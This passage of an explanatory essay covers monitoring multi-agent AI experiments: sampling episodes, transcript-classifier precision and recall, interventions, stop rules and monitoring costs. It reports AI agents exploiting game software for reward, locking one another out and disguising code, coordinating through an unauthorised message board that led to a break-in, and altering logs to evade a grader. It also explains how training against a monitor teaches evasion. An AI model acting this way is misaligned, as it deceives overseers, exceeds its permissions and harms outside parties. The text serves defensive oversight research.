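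The same measures can help to diagnose a fault. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used them in Cleanup, a game in which ten agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only if agents keep the river clean, and an agent loses 1 point each time it cleans. Total reward can be the same whether agents clean too little or too much, but sustainability is low if they clean too little, because the apples stop growing. If they clean too much, the cleaners lose points while the others eat, so equality is low.

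Gallego asked language models to write a program that controls the agents and then revise it three times. In Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average efficiency of 1.79 when the reward was the only feedback and 2.75 when the social measures were added. In Gathering, where the reward already showed which way to improve, the two kinds of feedback gave almost the same result (4.58 and 4.59). Gallego ran each condition only three times, and the ranges in Cleanup overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

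The formula for equality, one of the social measures, stops making sense when rewards can be negative, and it gave −15.9 in one Cleanup result. Good scores on these measures also don't rule out cheating. When Gallego told a model to attack the game's software, the model found exploits that multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures.

Other kinds of experiment need other measures. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. It tracked the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the shared version, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. The second measure showed that groups running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. They merged most of their changes, which on its own would have looked like good teamwork. Only the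 groups running Sonnet 5 did well on both measures.

When agents should work alone, researchers can usefully count the files that one run writes and another reads, which should be zero. This takes little computing power but requires logs that show which agent did what and when.

### Choosing which episodes to watch

Someone still has to look at episodes, because a measure can show that something changed without showing what it was. Researchers who study animals have long faced the same problem of seeing only part of what a group does. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, warns against recording whatever catches the observer's attention. In data Altmann helped collect, baboons seemed especially sociable around midday. The observers may have created this peak themselves, because they were more likely to take a midday break when nothing interesting was happening.

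Altmann still sees some value in unplanned watching, since observers often catch rare and important events this way. An experimenter can get both benefits by choosing episodes in different ways and keeping the results separate:

- Random episodes, with a fixed number from each stage of training and each type of task, show how common a behaviour is.
- Extreme episodes, such as those with the highest reward, the greatest length or the heaviest use of a shared server, are more likely to contain rare behaviour.
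- Episodes from just before and after a jump in any measure help to explain what changed.

A small random sample, like a small pilot run, shows common behaviour but will probably miss rare behaviour. Watching a random sample would probably have revealed box surfing in hide-and-seek once it was common, but it would be a poor way to find the first agent to leave a note on a server.

Pooling random episodes with extreme ones gives misleading rates. Suppose an experimenter finds copied answers in one of 100 random episodes and in eight of 50 extreme ones. The best estimate of how often agents copy is 1%, from the random episodes. Pooling all 150 would give 6%.

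Altmann also describes focal sampling, in which the observer follows one individual for a set time and records everything it does to others and, where possible, everything they do to it. With language-model agents, this means reading one agent's transcript along with the transcripts of any agents whose files it read. Stanford Medicine's *Observational Methods*, a guide for people who study animals, also lists scan sampling, in which the observer notes what each member of a group is doing. A scan of all of OpenAI's running agents on 9 July might have shown many of them creating oddly named directories on the same server.

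Observation mainly requires people's time. Short games are quick to watch, but some language-model transcripts contain millions of words, so experimenters need software to choose which passages to read.

### Transcript classifiers

A transcript classifier is a program, often a language model, that reads the record of a run and flags signs of a particular behaviour. Its recall is the share of transcripts containing the behaviour that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

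Suppose a training run produces 10,000 transcripts, and 0.5% of them, or 50, contain unauthorised messages. A classifier with 80% recall flags 40 of these and misses ten. If it also flags 1% of the 9,950 unaffected transcripts, it produces about 100 false alarms. Its precision is therefore

40 / (40 + 100) ≈ 29%.

Most of the flags are wrong, but the classifier still saves a lot of reading. To find 40 affected transcripts, a person would have to read 140 flagged transcripts or about 8,000 random ones.

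With behaviour this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 33%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 80%. An easier option is to have a slower, more careful reviewer check the 140 flags. If that reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, 36 correct and ten false remain. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several such layers: probes of the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model and investigating agents, and finally people.

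Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody knows how many cases the classifier missed. In this example, ten affected transcripts remain among 9,860 unflagged ones, and reading 300 of those at random would give a 26% chance of finding even one. To measure recall, experimenters need a set of transcripts with known cases. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current activity. However, known cases resemble past behaviour, so recall on a new kind of interaction may be lower. A feature search like the one in the Diplomacy study is more suitable for behaviour that nobody has described yet.

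Group behaviour is easier to detect in one way, because experimenters need to catch only one member of a group to stop a run, and can then trace the others through the resource they share. When ten agents use a message board, a classifier with only 20% recall would flag at least one of them 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, because copies of one model tend to write in similar ways. Even so, a strict classifier with few false alarms may be more useful here than a sensitive one.

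Experimenters can also show the classifier related transcripts together, such as those from all runs that wrote to the same directory, to help it catch coordination in which each agent's part looks harmless on its own.

### After a finding

A single episode shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs or what usually follows. After noticing conflict between agents in real use, Anthropic addressed this problem by recreating the situation with three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and none had information about the others at first.

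Over four hours, the agents often concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out;
- by passivity, when all but one gave up;
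- by truce, when all of them agreed on a solution;
- not at all.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A researcher who ran only one episode could have drawn almost any conclusion about the older models.

Even the full distribution of endings does not show attacks that agents later reversed. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. An experiment meant to show whether agents attack one another should also report how often they used force at any point in an episode.

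Repeating an evaluation 120 times takes much less compute than repeating a training run. Anthropic's figures show how finished models vary from one episode to the next, but not how often training produces a behaviour. To measure that, experimenters have to train again from different random seeds. They may have enough compute for only a few such runs, in which case they should report the result of each one, since an average of three can hide a run that ended quite differently.

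The next step is to find the cause with an intervention. The right test depends on what the experimenter suspects.

| Suspicion | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers punish price cuts | Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut theirs, and the first seller loses money |
| Agents rely on messages | Replace a message with a real one from another episode | The receiver acts on the new message |
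| A team uses a private code | Pair agents from separate training runs | The score falls |
| Agents don't respond to one another | Hide what they observe of one another | The score stays the same |
| Separate runs share a channel | Give each run its own copy of the resource | The agents stop sharing answers |
| Fighting preserves the apples | Disable the beam | The apples run out sooner |

Experimenters should save the system's state before they change anything. OpenAI did this on 5 July, when it preserved the compromised server's storage before replacing it.

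Researchers who have no specific suspicion can delay or corrupt some messages and see what changes. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe this as a way to test whether a system can cope with failures. They also warn that permanently rewording everything agents send can disrupt hidden signals but may also remove details the agents need for their work.

### Deciding when to stop a run

Under rules that OpenAI announced after July 2026, its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people on call may end the experiment. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

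Under the new rule, staff who are unsure would need a reason to let an evaluation continue. On 27 June, they let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. The judgement that "the board is real but seems harmless" would no longer be enough. The rule applies only if the system classes the alert as serious. OpenAI intends to list unauthorised coordination between runs among the triggers for escalation, but in August it was still working out the severity levels.

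OpenAI claims, in hindsight, that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a modest claim. The main message board started late on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came early on 11 July. An alarm could therefore have fit OpenAI's description and still have come more than a day after the first message, early enough to prevent the break-in but too late to prevent the collaboration.

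Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that closely watching agents' logs is a basic part of monitoring agents. The evaluation that led to the break-in tested hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so it is hard to see why it did not count as high-risk.

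### The cost of monitoring

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of a run and is required for its most capable training runs. With a fixed budget, that leaves about 83% as much computing power for the training itself (1/1.2). This is a serious expense for a large developer, but the July incident was also expensive because it led to a pause in training and weeks of investigation.

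Monitoring a random tenth of the agents would cut the overhead to about 2%, if overhead rises in proportion to the number monitored. This would work well for catching large groups. It would have covered about 120 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. But if only two agents were exchanging answers, the chance of monitoring at least one of them would be 19%. Developers could monitor a tenth of the agents on most tasks and every agent on tasks that no model has solved.

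False alarms are a problem too, especially if staff must pause a run whenever they can't rule out unintended interaction. Stopping 20,000 agents because of one ambiguous transcript would be wasteful, and staff who had to do it every day might start clearing alerts too readily. OpenAI is building tools that can stop only a particular task, type of agent or group of runs, which would make a cautious rule easier to follow.

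### Agents that learn to avoid the monitor

A monitor can lose its value if developers use it to train the agents it watches. Suppose 100 episodes contain secret messages and the monitor flags 80 of them. If flagged episodes lose their reward, training reinforces whatever the agents did in the other 20. Agents may learn to stop sending messages or to send them without mentioning it in their reasoning, and the number of flags falls in both cases.

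OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage misbehaviour during training. This could also encourage agents to evade monitoring, and OpenAI's account of its monitoring covers how to avoid that. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement. Logs of what agents do are also harder to evade than monitors that read their reasoning, because an agent can't use a shared server without contacting it.

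In July, some agents tried to erase or alter their records so that the automatic grader would not detect cheating. According to OpenAI, they were very open about this in their chains of thought. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, and says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR, however, found that agents had altered some of the transcripts it studied. The two findings may concern different records, but both are good reasons to store logs where agents can't reach them.

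### Isolation or observation

Some people would spend the money on isolation instead of monitoring. For experiments in which agents should work alone, they are largely right, and closing shared channels should come first. If every agent had used its own read-only copy of the package server, there would have been no message board to detect. Isolation also works against behaviour that nobody has imagined, whereas a monitor catches only behaviour it can recognise.

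Isolation can still fail without anyone noticing, as it did when OpenAI's agents started a new message board within days of the rebuild. They also used software flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's developer knew about. OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully reliable. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, and it monitors for attempts to get round them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise combines sandboxes with close monitoring of models that staff use internally.

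In many experiments, researchers can't isolate the agents because the experiment depends on their interaction. Agents that play hide-and-seek, set prices or divide up a software project have to affect one another, and they may do so in ways nobody planned. Researchers therefore have to watch how the agents interact.
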